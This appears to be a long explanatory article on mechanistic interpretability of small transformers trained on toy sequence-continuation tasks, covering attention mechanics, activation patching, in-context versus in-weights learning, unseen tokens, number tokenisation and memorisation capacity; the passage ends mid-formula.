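# Sequence-continuation tasks as toy models of induction and pattern completion in transformers

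## What is a sequence-continuation task, and why train a small transformer on one?

In a sequence-continuation task, a model receives the first terms of a sequence and must predict the next one. After 2, 4, 6, it should give most of its probability to 8. Large language models do much the same with words. They are transformers, neural networks that take a string of symbols and return a probability for each symbol that could follow. Researchers also train very small transformers from scratch only on short sequences of numbers or letters. They do this because the experimenter wrote the rule behind the data, and so knows the right answer to every prompt, and because the network has few enough parts that researchers can examine them and work out how it produces its answers.

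Examining a network's internals in this way is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The survey includes work on arithmetic in toy models, which are networks small enough to analyse in full, among the early research that moved the field from image classifiers to language.

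### Four families of task

The sequences in this literature look much alike on the page. They differ in where the information about the next term comes from.

| Family | Prompt | Next term | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | K, Q, B | T | The list K, Q, B, T, which appeared in training |
| Repeated random block | 7, 2, 9, 4, 7, 2, 9 | 4 | The first copy of the block, earlier in the prompt |
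| Constant step | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | The last term and the size of the step |
| Recurrence with unknown parameters | 3, 7, 4, 9, 8 | 6 | A formula whose numbers the prompt reveals only indirectly |

The order of a fixed list has no underlying rule. T follows B because it did so in training, and a model that wasn't trained on the list has no basis for predicting T.

The repeated block is the opposite case, since the experimenter draws it at random and past experience doesn't help. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) draws L symbols uniformly at random, repeats them once to make a sequence of length 2L, and measures the model's error on the second half. No model can beat chance on the first half, so excluding it isolates copying. *CogScale* (2026), a benchmark for sequence processing, uses the same design and raises the difficulty by lengthening the sequence or enlarging the set of symbols. It also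 has a variant in which a short motif repeats and the model must fill in values hidden inside it.

In a constant-step sequence, each term equals the previous one plus a step d. If d is the same in every sequence, the model can predict the next term from the last one alone, but if d varies, it needs at least two terms to find d. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) tests the pretrained language model GPT-2 Small on the simplest case, a step of one, using numerals, number words and months. Some prompts scatter the terms through sentences about people born in February, March and April. Months are a borderline case because the step is constant but the order is a fixed list, and nothing in the spelling of "March" indicates that "April" comes next.

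A recurrence is a formula that computes each term from earlier ones. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, use

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + c (mod m),

where "mod m" means keeping only the remainder after division by m. Setting a = 1 gives a constant step again, except that the numbers wrap round at m. The example in the table has a = 2, c = 1 and m = 11. Someone who knew only that m = 11 could recover the rest from the first three terms: 3a + c leaves remainder 7 and 7a + c leaves remainder 4, so 4a leaves remainder 8, which makes a = 2 and then c = 1. A model that continues such sequences for values of a and c absent from training must do something that amounts to this, though not necessarily by solving equations.

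Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, let each term depend on the two before it:

qₜ = a₁·qₜ₋₁ + a₂·qₜ₋₂ (mod p),

usually with p = 127. The rule a₁ = a₂ = 1 produces a Fibonacci sequence that runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89, and then drops to 17, because 55 + 89 = 144 and 144 − 127 = 17. Only one of their set-ups belongs in the fourth family, the one where each sequence follows a single rule from a pool and the prompt carries no label to identify it. There the model's score starts at the fourth term. The first two terms are arbitrary starting values, and the third is the earliest evidence of which rule is in force.

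All these tasks require only the next term. The earlier *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (2022) trained transformers to write out the recurrence itself. That is a different requirement, because a model can predict next terms well without containing an explicit formula.

A few terms alone never determine how a sequence continues. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if the terms double, or with 7 if the gap grows by one each time. In a synthetic task, the program that generated the data defines the right answer, and the model has a fair chance of predicting it only to the extent that its training data reflect the rules that program tends to use.

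### One prompt through a small transformer

In a sequence-continuation task, the prompt might be 2, 4, 6 and the vocabulary the whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) describes in full a suitable network with one layer, one attention head, and vectors of two numbers, so every internal state can be plotted in two dimensions. The paper uses a different task, repeating the most recent even number whenever a plus sign appears, but the machinery is the same for any sequence.

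The network processes a prompt as a series of units called tokens. In the toy tasks, each number is usually one token. In language models, the same word can be split into tokens in different ways. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which can be a single token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

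Each token then becomes a learned vector, its embedding. The network adds a second learned vector for the token's position. Without the position vector, a one-layer model at the final 6 could not tell 2, 4, 6 from 4, 2, 6. The sum, eᵢ = xᵢ + pᵢ, is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the network keeps at each position. Every later component takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one component writes stays there for later ones to use unless something cancels it.

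So far, the position holding 6 contains no information about the 2 or the 4. An attention head moves that information there. At each position, the head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including itself, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose the weights are 0.05 on the 2, 0.90 on the 4 and 0.05 on the 6. The head averages the three values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at the last position. This adds information, mostly about the 4, to what that position already held.

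Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines which positions the head copies from, and the output-value part determines what it copies and how that affects the prediction. One can study either part while holding the other fixed.

Next comes the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer. It processes each position on its own, and so cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the prompt. What it can do is combine what is already there in a non-linear way. In Mahajne and Moldwin's network it expands the two numbers at each position to 32, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to two. In symbols, the whole layer is

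zᵢ = eᵢ + attention(e)ᵢ, and then hᵢ = zᵢ + MLP(zᵢ).

For this prompt, the attention head could copy the 4 to the position of the 6, and the MLP could turn the pair into an 8. We would need experiments to find out whether a trained network works this way.

A final matrix converts hᵢ into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, 8, 10 and 7, with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

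Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The correct token here is 8, so the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If it had been 10, the loss would have been about 2.17. An optimiser then adjusts all the model's learned numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Experimenters can choose which positions count towards the loss. Chen and colleagues include only those where the preceding terms make a prediction possible.

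The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the right token. A model that has stored "after 6 comes 8" and a model that works out the step get the same loss if their probabilities agree. Removing the attention head and the MLP gives the extreme case of storing. The embedding then goes straight to the logits, so the prediction at each position can depend only on the token there. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer, and the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token in the training data. It is a lookup table, which stores the next token for each current token and ignores the rest of the prompt.

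### Testing what a component does

A network's correct answers don't show which procedure it used. To continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, it could double the last term and subtract the one before it (2 × 6 − 4 = 8), or add the last two terms and subtract the one before them (6 + 4 − 2 = 8). Both procedures work on any sequence with a constant step. Researchers distinguish between such procedures by intervening on the network while it runs. They are trying to find the circuit, which is the set of connected components that together carry out the computation.

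Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much performance drops. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish zero ablation, which replaces the component's output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They find mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Neither method shows why a head matters, because ablating it damages the answer whether the head carries the step or more general information, such as the fact that the prompt contains numbers.

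Activation patching is more selective. It uses two prompts and three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts. For example, the prompts 2, 4, 6 and 4, 5, 6 end in the same token but have different steps, so the first leads to 8 and the second to 7. The first run uses the first prompt and saves the output of one attention head at the last position. The second run uses the second prompt normally, for comparison. The third run repeats the second but replaces the head's output at that position with the saved one. If the prediction moves from 7 towards 8, the saved output carried information about the difference between the two prompts. This change is usually measured using the difference between two logits. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* compares the logit of the correct answer with that of the last term in the prompt.

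Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of copying determines what patching tests. Copying an output from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted output into an intact run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original output. Neither result implies the other. In some models, backup heads take over when a main head fails, making the main head look less important than it is. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

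### In the weights or in the prompt

The four families separate two ways of getting an answer right. In-weights learning, which a fixed list requires, means predicting from associations that training stored in the parameters. In-context learning, which a fresh random block requires, means predicting from information in the current prompt, with the parameters unchanged. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) makes this distinction.

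The labels can be slightly misleading, because a model that copies from its prompt must have learned how to copy, and that skill is stored in its weights. The prompt supplies the content. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tests whether a model relies on that content by replacing the embeddings of chosen tokens with random vectors, which erases anything the model had learned about those particular tokens, and checking whether it still completes the task. The model would succeed if it matched positions in the prompt, but not if it relied on having learned that "after 6 comes 8".

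A model can also use both in-weight and in-context learning. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen et al., 2024) analyses a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-weight predictor and an in-context one. This is useful for thinking about constant-step sequences, where either predictor can often give the right answer. After 2, 4, 6, a model might predict 8 by adding the step it finds in the prompt, or because 8 followed 6 very often in its training data.

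### Two kinds of toy model, and Nanda's case for one of them

The phrase "toy model" covers two kinds of model. The first is a small language model. The toy transformers of Elhage and colleagues, for example, have at most two layers and no MLPs, but they are language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Researchers first named induction heads in models like these. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The second kind of toy model is trained on a synthetic task instead of natural language.

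Both models are small, but the language model is harder to take in. For a single head in it, the table of how each attended token affects each possible next token has around 2.5 billion entries. With the 11 numbers used above, the same table would have 121. Elhage and colleagues concede that although no algorithmic mystery remains in their one-layer model, it contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

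Neel Nanda, that paper's second author, set out the case for synthetic tasks in a list of open problems he wrote for people entering the field. A language model has to learn everything about language at once, whereas a network trained on a synthetic task normally has only that task to learn. The researcher knows exactly how the data was generated and what the best possible solution is, and the model is tiny. This makes such networks good practice for beginners and useful for testing the field's methods, since a technique for checking explanations is much easier to judge on a problem whose answer is already known. His more ambitious proposal was to take something puzzling about neural networks, build the smallest setting that still shows it, reverse-engineer the resulting model, and then check whether the findings hold in other models.

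The list includes several of the tasks described here as open problems. In the public spreadsheet that tracks it, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Fibonacci-style recurrences are problem 3.7, rated suitable for beginners, and repeated stretches of random tokens are problem 3.16. For problem 3.24, on how memorisation works, the suggested approach is to train a transformer on a fixed set of random strings. Continuing common sequences such as 1, 2, 3, 4 or Monday, Tuesday is problem 2.2, listed separately among questions about pretrained language models.

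Nanda was less excited about algorithmic tasks in general than about some other categories on his list. He thought it was hard to build a toy model that captures a real puzzle, because researchers have to work out which features of the large model matter and keep those. Small choices, such as which loss to use or whether a special token marks the end of the input, can make a task much easier or harder to learn. He had analyzed a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder), and he guessed that the trigonometric method he found there would not carry over to other problems, though some of the broader insights might. He considered it an open scientific question how far findings from small models carry over to large ones.

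In July 2024 he added a note saying that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He pointed out that it does not discuss sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal states into more readable parts.

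## What can a model learn from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 5, 7, 9?

Suppose the whole training set consists of two lists, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 5, 7, 9, which appear equally often. A person would probably say that both follow the rule "add 2". No published experiment seems to use exactly this pair, so the example is worked out by hand, with experiments on related tasks cited where they help.

### Two lists with no number in common

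The lists share no number, so the current number always determines the next one. A lookup table with six entries (2→4, 4→6, 6→8, 3→5, 5→7 and 7→9) therefore makes no mistakes. It needs no attention head, because nothing earlier in the prompt adds any information.

Only the first term is uncertain. If a start token opens every sequence and the first number counts towards the loss, a model does best by giving 2 and 3 a probability of one half each. Its loss on that prediction is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The loss on the other three predictions can approach zero, so the lowest average over all four is about 0.17 nats. A network that reaches this value has learned all it can from the data, whether it stored six transitions or found the rule "add 2".

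A bigger network, even one with many heads and MLPs, could still solve our two lists with the table alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that every transformer, however deep, contains the direct path from embedding to logits that makes up a zero-layer model. In larger models this path often handles pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Adding 2, 3, 4, 5

We can add a third list, 2, 3, 4, 5, that is as common as the other two. Then 4 is followed by 6 in one list and by 5 in another, and 3 is followed by 5 or by 4. The best a lookup table can do after a 3 or a 4 is split its probability evenly, which gives a loss of ln 2 each time. Every model has that loss after an opening 2, since either 4 or 3 may follow and there is no earlier number to use. But a model that also uses the previous term can predict with certainty that 6 follows 2, 4 and that 5 follows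 3, 4.

The 4 comes second in 2, 4, 6, 8 and third in 2, 3, 4, 5, so a network with position vectors could tell the two cases apart by the position of the 4, without any attention. An experimenter can rule this out by adding 3, 4, 5, 6. The prompts 2, 4 and 3, 4 then have the same current number in the same position and differ only in the previous term.

To use the previous term, the network needs an attention head that copies it to the current position, such as a previous-token head, which always attends to the position just before the current one. Elhage and colleagues found a similar head in a one-layer language model, which attends to either the current token or the one before it. They explain that such a head can work when position vectors are sinusoidal, because moving one position rotates the vector and the head's query-key circuit can learn that rotation.

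### A constant step without an MLP

If the previous term is a and the current term is b, the step is b − a, so the next term is b + (b − a) = 2b − a.

It might seem that the network needs an MLP to combine a and b. It doesn't, because it never has to write down the value 2b − a. It only has to give that number the highest logit. One suitable score for each candidate y is minus its squared distance from the right answer:

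−(y − (2b − a))² = (4b − 2a)y − y² − (2b − a)².

The last term is the same for every y, and softmax ignores anything added equally to all logits. What remains is

(4b − 2a)y − y² = (4by − y²) + (−2ay).

No part of the expression multiplies a by b. The direct path can supply the first bracket, which depends only on the current term, and a previous-token head can supply the second, which depends only on the previous term.

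We can build this with vectors of two numbers, plus the extra entries the head uses to find the previous position. Let the embedding of each number n be (n, 1). The head multiplies the first entry of the previous number's vector by −½ and the second by zero, then adds the result to the residual stream, which becomes (b − a/2, 1). Let the output vector for each candidate y be (4y, −y²). Multiplying the matching entries of these two vectors and adding the products gives the score above.

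For the prompt 2, 4, the stream holds (3, 1). The logits are 35 for 5, 36 for 6 and 35 for 7, so the model predicts 6. For 3, 4, the stream holds (2.5, 1), and the logits are 24 for 4, 25 for 5 and 24 for 6, so the model predicts 5. A logit lead of one gives the predicted number a probability of only about 0.56, but multiplying all the output vectors by five raises it to about 0.99.

The −y² term makes it possible for every number to score highest. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes an earlier result that, in an output layer without a bias term, a token can never score highest if its output vector lies strictly inside the shape that the other tokens' output vectors enclose. If the output vector for y were just 4y, the numbers would lie along a line, and only the smallest and the largest could ever score highest. Adding −y² bends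 the line into a parabola, so every number is a corner of the shape they enclose.

The construction works only when the answer is in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10, the correct continuation of 2, 9 is 16, but 10 gets the highest score. The head's attention is also never perfectly sharp. If it puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous term and 0.1 on the current one, the peak is off by a tenth of the step, so the right answer still gets the highest score for any step smaller than five.

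The construction also leaves out layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales each position's vector before a component uses it. Rescaling the final vector wouldn't change which token has the largest logit, because every logit would change by the same factor. But rescaling the vectors before the head uses them could change it, because the vectors for the 2 and the 4 might shrink by different amounts.

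Most rules on two terms don't split into a separate contribution from each term. One example is the rule for sequences of 0s and 1s in which the next term is 1 exactly when the last two differ. If the current and previous terms add separate contributions to the logits, then the logit of 1 minus the logit of 0, summed over the prompts 0, 1 and 1, 0, must equal the same sum over 0, 0 and 1, 1. The rule requires the first sum to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of contributions works. Elhage and colleagues found a related weakness in their one-layer language models, where a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

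All this shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, since a network could also store each pair of terms separately. We also can't always tell from the loss curve when a network has learned a rule. In the small network of Mahajne and Moldwin, the loss fell from the start, but for about 7,500 steps the model performed at chance at the positions where the rule applied. During those steps it was learning how common each token was and how to recognise the plus sign.

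The construction needs embeddings that place the numbers at equal distances along a line. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies when training produces that arrangement. Its toy model adds the learned vectors of two numbers and passes the result to an MLP, which must identify the sum. Suppose 6 + 8 was in the training data and 5 + 9 was not. If the vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those for 6 and 8, the MLP receives an input it already handles correctly, and it answers 14. Training on any two pairs of numbers with the same sum pushes their vectors to add up to the same point. For ten numbers, the paper's theory predicted that this would begin to force all the vectors onto a line once training covered about 40% of the possible sums. The trained networks changed at about the same percentage.

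If we apply the same reasoning to 2b − a, our three lists exert no such pressure. They contain six two-term prompts with a known continuation (2, 4; 4, 6; 3, 5; 5, 7; 2, 3; and 3, 4), and each leads to a different number. Adding the list 3, 4, 5, 6 creates the first overlap, because 2, 4 and 4, 5 both lead to 6. I therefore expect that a model could easily memorise data this sparse, though small transformers trained on many more sequences do infer numerical rules from the prompt.

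### Three candidate solutions and the prompts that separate them

At least three solutions fit the original two lists perfectly: the lookup table, "add 2", and "repeat the last difference". To tell them apart, we have to try prompts that were not in the training data, or withhold a transition from training.

| Prompt | Lookup table | Add 2 | Repeat the last difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
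| 2, 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | No entry | 10 | Undefined, with only one term |
| 2, 4, with 4→6 withheld | No entry | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 4, with 4→6 withheld | No entry | 6 | 5 |

The prompts 2, 3 and 2, 5 can identify a model that uses the difference between terms, but they can't distinguish "add 2" from the lookup table. Withholding 4→6 from training can distinguish those two. The prompt in the last row distinguishes all three solutions.

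A real network will always produce some answer, even where the table has no entry. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes an idealised memoriser that stores the answers to 3,830 additions modulo 113 and scores every candidate answer zero on the 8,939 pairs it has not seen. A random choice among the tied candidates is right once in 113 times. In a trained network, random starting values and side effects of the other transitions would break the tie. One correct answer on a withheld transition is therefore weak evidence, and it would be better to withhold each transition in turn and repeat the training from several random starts.

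An analysis of the same memoriser can also mislead. Averaging its outputs over all pairs with the same sum raises its accuracy to 100%, but the arithmetic comes from the averaging, which groups the pairs by the right answer.

A network can sometimes recover a missing entry if errors on it have consequences elsewhere. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray left one of the eight possible three-cell patterns out of the loss wherever it occurred. Guessing from similar patterns fails because changing any one cell reverses the answer.

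The networks had to predict four steps in a row from their own earlier predictions, so a wrong guess on the hidden pattern spoiled later predictions that counted. They recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs, and in 47 of 60 when Gray trained for longer on patterns that had failed at first. On a related rule, networks that predicted only one step failed in all ten runs. One-step prediction is closer to ordinary training on our two lists, where the network always receives the true preceding terms, so a wrong guess after 4 doesn't affect later predictions.

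Gray did get a similar result with ordinary next-token training on chains of two operations. The network had to handle a pair of operations it had never seen together, but it had seen each of them in other pairs. If we withhold 4→6, a model can fill the gap only if it has treated the other five transitions as cases of a common rule.

People also tend to choose tests that can't separate their hypotheses. *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment in which young adults were told that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and had to discover the rule by proposing their own triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "add 2" and proposes 8, 10, 12 will be told that it fits, but it fits both rules. A triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 9, is much more informative. Similarly, testing a network on more sequences with a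 step of two can't show whether it adds 2 or repeats the difference.

### Numbers that training never contained

Another problem with the prompt 8 is that 10 appears in neither list. A model could have learned "add 2" for every number it was trained on and still fail to answer 10.

A whole-number token is just a label. The token for 10 doesn't encode that 10 is two more than 8 unless training has adjusted its vectors to reflect that. If a number never appears in the input, the loss never adjusts its embedding, which stays at its random starting value apart from any weight decay.

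On the output side the situation is worse. Each training step lowers the scores of wrong answers, and a number that never appears is always a wrong answer. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show that the output vectors of such tokens also become nearly identical. For plain gradient descent, they prove that one step changes the distance between two of these vectors as follows:

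new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay (which shrinks all the output weights a little at each step), r is the maximum length of the final internal vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives to an unseen token. Once the model fits its data well, p is close to zero and the distance shrinks at every step. In experiments with the more common optimiser AdamW, the vectors grew more alike even without weight decay.

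Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences with logic puzzles, using 100 tokens kept out of training. A standard transformer solved puzzles with familiar variable names but failed when even one name was an unseen token. It ignored the new name or wrote a familiar one in its place. Freezing the embeddings at their starting values let the models handle new names. Unseen tokens also have unusually similar vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models, which include 99 deliberately unused tokens. The average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors (1 means the same direction) was 0.78 in the smallest model, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 in the largest, compared with 0.01.

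However, freezing the embeddings wouldn't help our model get from 8 to 10. In a logic puzzle, the prompt contains everything the model needs to know about a new name, but the prompt 4, 6, 8 doesn't show which unfamiliar token stands for 10.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) helps clarify which tasks transformers can do with symbols they didn't see in training. For example, a model might learn to label AA as "same" and AB as "different", then be tested on CC and CD. The paper proves that a sufficiently wide transformer can generalise to the new symbols, given enough varied training data, because the answer depends only on whether the symbols match. When the answer is itself an unseen symbol, transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy it from the prompt, but adding one trainable parameter to each attention head fixes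 this. Continuing a constant step is harder than either task, since the model must know how large each number is.

Splitting numbers into digits makes this problem much smaller. If training contains plenty of two-digit numbers, a model can have learned the tokens 4 and 7 even if it has never seen 47. Splitting wouldn't help in our example, because neither 1 nor 0 appears in the lists. Among large models, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

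Splitting numbers into digits also changes what the model has to learn. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. With whole-number tokens, the model must produce an answer such as 578 in one step, and an error in one digit counts as a completely wrong answer. With digit tokens, it makes three separate predictions, each with its own loss. The best digit models got every test sum right, while the best whole-number models averaged 85%.

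To find out whether the input or the output mattered, Baeumel and colleagues also trained models that read digits and wrote whole numbers, and models that did the reverse. They conclude that the output format determines how training goes. The final accuracies support this less clearly than the training curves do, since the best models of both mixed types reached about 99%. Stronger evidence comes from classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors just before the answer, which could recover all three digits from models that output whole numbers, but only the first digit to be written from models that output digits.

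Writing numbers backwards made the task easier for digit models, because each carry was available when the model needed it. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on the last. After 194, 197 the next term is 200, and the model must write the 2 before it reaches the units, where 7 + 3 produces a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that the digit-based models Mistral and Gemma had little information about the last digit of a sum while writing the first. The paper suggests that they look only one digit ahead. One digit wouldn't be enough here, because the tens digit is 9 and overflows only if the units carry.

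*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two ways of splitting six-digit numbers into tokens in an addition task. It reported that a model with three-digit chunks learned embeddings that encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When most of the numbers were single tokens, the embeddings showed no such structure.

### Why no list of terms settles the rule

More training data would rule out some of the candidate solutions, but there would always be others. The formula 2n gives the terms 2, 4, 6, 8 for n = 1, 2, 3, 4. So does

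2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

for any value of c, because the product is zero at each of those four positions. At n = 5 the product is 24, so the fifth term is 10 + 24c. Setting c = 1 gives 34, and c = −1/8 gives 7. To make the fifth term any number k, we set c = (k − 10)/24. If someone then tells us that the fifth term is 10, we can add a factor of (n − 5) and do the same with the sixth.

Philosophers know the problem from Wittgenstein. *Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg, 2020) discusses his example of a pupil who has learned to continue the series "+2" and does so correctly up to 1000. The pupil then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and protests that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4". Saul Kripke later went further, using such cases to challenge the idea that there are any facts about what our words mean (*Rule-Following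 and Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022).

We can test a toy model more thoroughly than the teacher can test the pupil, because the set of possible prompts is finite. With the numbers 0 to 10 there are only 121 two-term prompts, and trying them all would tell us exactly what the network predicts after any two terms. There are another 1,331 prompts with three terms. But a network that stored 121 answers in a table could match one that computed 2b − a on all the two-term prompts, so we would have to look inside the network to find out which it does.

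## How does memorising a list differ from continuing ordinary text?

Researchers can train the same transformer, with the same loss, on newspaper articles or on a list such as K, Q, B, T. The two kinds of data differ in at least five ways.

| Property | Memorising a list | Continuing ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Possible continuations | Only T after K, Q, B | Tea, coffee, water and others after "She poured herself a cup of" |
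| Repetition in training | The same list thousands of times | Most long passages once or a few times, but some licences and quotations very often |
| Token frequencies | Usually equal, with K as common as Q | Very unequal, with "the" far more common than "bicycle" |
| Dependence on the prompt | The last token or two, always in the same place | Anything earlier, such as a name from the previous page |
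| Tasks sharing the weights | One | Grammar, facts, arithmetic, code and many more |

The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how many continuations are possible. Suppose tea follows "a cup of" half the time, coffee 30% of the time and water 20%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of about 1.03 nats, and no model can do better on new text. A model can reach a lower loss on its training text by memorising which drink came next in each sentence, but this doesn't help with other sentences. The list K, Q, B, T has only one possible continuation at each step, so the loss can approach zero.

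Transformers can store more information when facts are repeated more often during training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which they stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

In text, a token's frequency is very roughly proportional to one over its rank (Zipf's law), so the tenth most common token appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this law exactly, the 100 most common tokens would make up about 46% of the text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary about 6%. A model that learned only these frequencies would lower its loss from 10.8 nats to about 7.6. When all tokens are equally common, learning their frequencies doesn't lower the loss.

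The model also uses the prompt differently in each case. In a memorised list, the last token or two always determine the next item. In ordinary text such as "Maria lent Tom her bicycle, and a week later he gave it back to", the answer is Maria even if the training data never mentioned her and Tom together. The model has to find her name in the prompt, where it could be almost anywhere.

The many tasks in text share the same weights, so they can interfere with each other. For example, the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues made the incorrect phrase "keep … in bay" more likely.

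### A one-layer transformer that can only memorise

Two interpretability researchers studied pure memorisation by training one-layer transformers on data with no pattern to find. Each example, which they call a fact, has two input tokens and a label to predict. They picked the token pairs at random from 1,024 possible pairs and spread the labels evenly among them, so knowing some of the facts doesn't help with the rest. For each version of the network, they searched for the largest number of facts it could learn perfectly in at least one of 11 runs from different random starts. Training could go through all the chosen facts 50,000 times or more.

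They then switched the network's parts on and off in every combination. Adding the MLP mattered most, letting the network learn 60% to 373% more facts. Attention mattered much less. They tried replacing it with fixed, equal weights on the two tokens, and also removing it altogether by giving each position its own embedding table and adding the two vectors. In the barest networks, with no MLP and no normalisation, all three versions learned about 208 facts. In all the others, fixed weights beat learned attention by 8% to 39%, and separate tables did better still. Learned attention can do anything that equal weights can, so it must have done worse because it was harder to train. The task only needs attention to bring the two tokens' information together in one place.

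The MLP matters because random facts can include sets such as A, C → T; B, D → T; A, D → U; and B, C → U. Separate contributions from each token can't get all four right, just as they can't for the rule "1 exactly when the last two terms differ", but the MLP's neurons can respond to particular combinations of tokens.

These counts measure how many facts a network learned in training, which can be fewer than it could store. One version, with normalisation but no biases and no residual connection around the MLP, did almost as badly as networks without an MLP. A reader who reran the experiments found that this version got only 504 facts right when trained directly, but 672 when given the weights of a network trained without normalisation.

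The number of facts stored grew roughly as the square of the network's width. The number of parameters does too, so storage was roughly proportional to parameter count. This is expected if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Storing one of V equally likely labels takes log₂ V bits, so twice as many parameters can hold twice as many facts. Larger label vocabularies reduce the number of facts slightly, because each label takes more bits.

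### Writing the weights by hand

The researchers also challenged others to write weights that store as many facts as a trained network, without using gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to build one.

In their own attempt, they assign several neurons to each label and choose the weights so that those neurons are silent whenever that label is correct. For example, suppose three pairs lead to the label T, namely (C, F), (C, H) and (M, R). A neuron assigned to T gives C a weight of −1 in first place, and F and H a weight of +1 in second place. M and R get zero, and all other tokens get +1. The weights for each of the three pairs add up to zero, so the neuron stays silent. For an unrelated pair such as (B, F), they add up to 2, so the neuron fires and its negative output weight lowers the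 logit of T.

One neuron can't rule out every wrong answer. The pair C, J also adds up to zero, even if its label isn't T. So each label has several neurons, and it's enough for one of them to fire. The correct label always gets a logit of exactly zero, so the network is right if every other label's logit is negative.

When 90% accuracy was enough, this construction stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than training did, though the number grew with width at almost the same rate. When every fact had to be right, it fell further behind as the networks grew, and at one size it stored about 27 times fewer. Training only the output weights reduced the gap to about 3.5 times under both standards. The trained networks also seemed to mark a label with active neurons, while the construction used silent ones, so a hand-written network could match a trained one without explaining how it works. One of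 the researchers later reported that AI agents had found hand-written weights that seemed to do about as well as training, but he had not finished checking them.

The task becomes much easier if the MLP has one more neuron than there are input tokens. The first token selects a neuron, the second writes the label's number into it, and the output layer picks the nearest label, much as the parabola picked the nearest number in the constant-step construction. This solution stores every possible pair, but the researchers doubt that training would find it.

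Others have found similar gaps between trained and hand-written networks. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), a network learned a table of random bits at about 2 bits per parameter, while the best hand-written solution managed 1.58. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, give a formula for an MLP that stores facts without any training:

MLP(q) = (1/F) · Σᵢ vᵢ · K(kᵢ, q).

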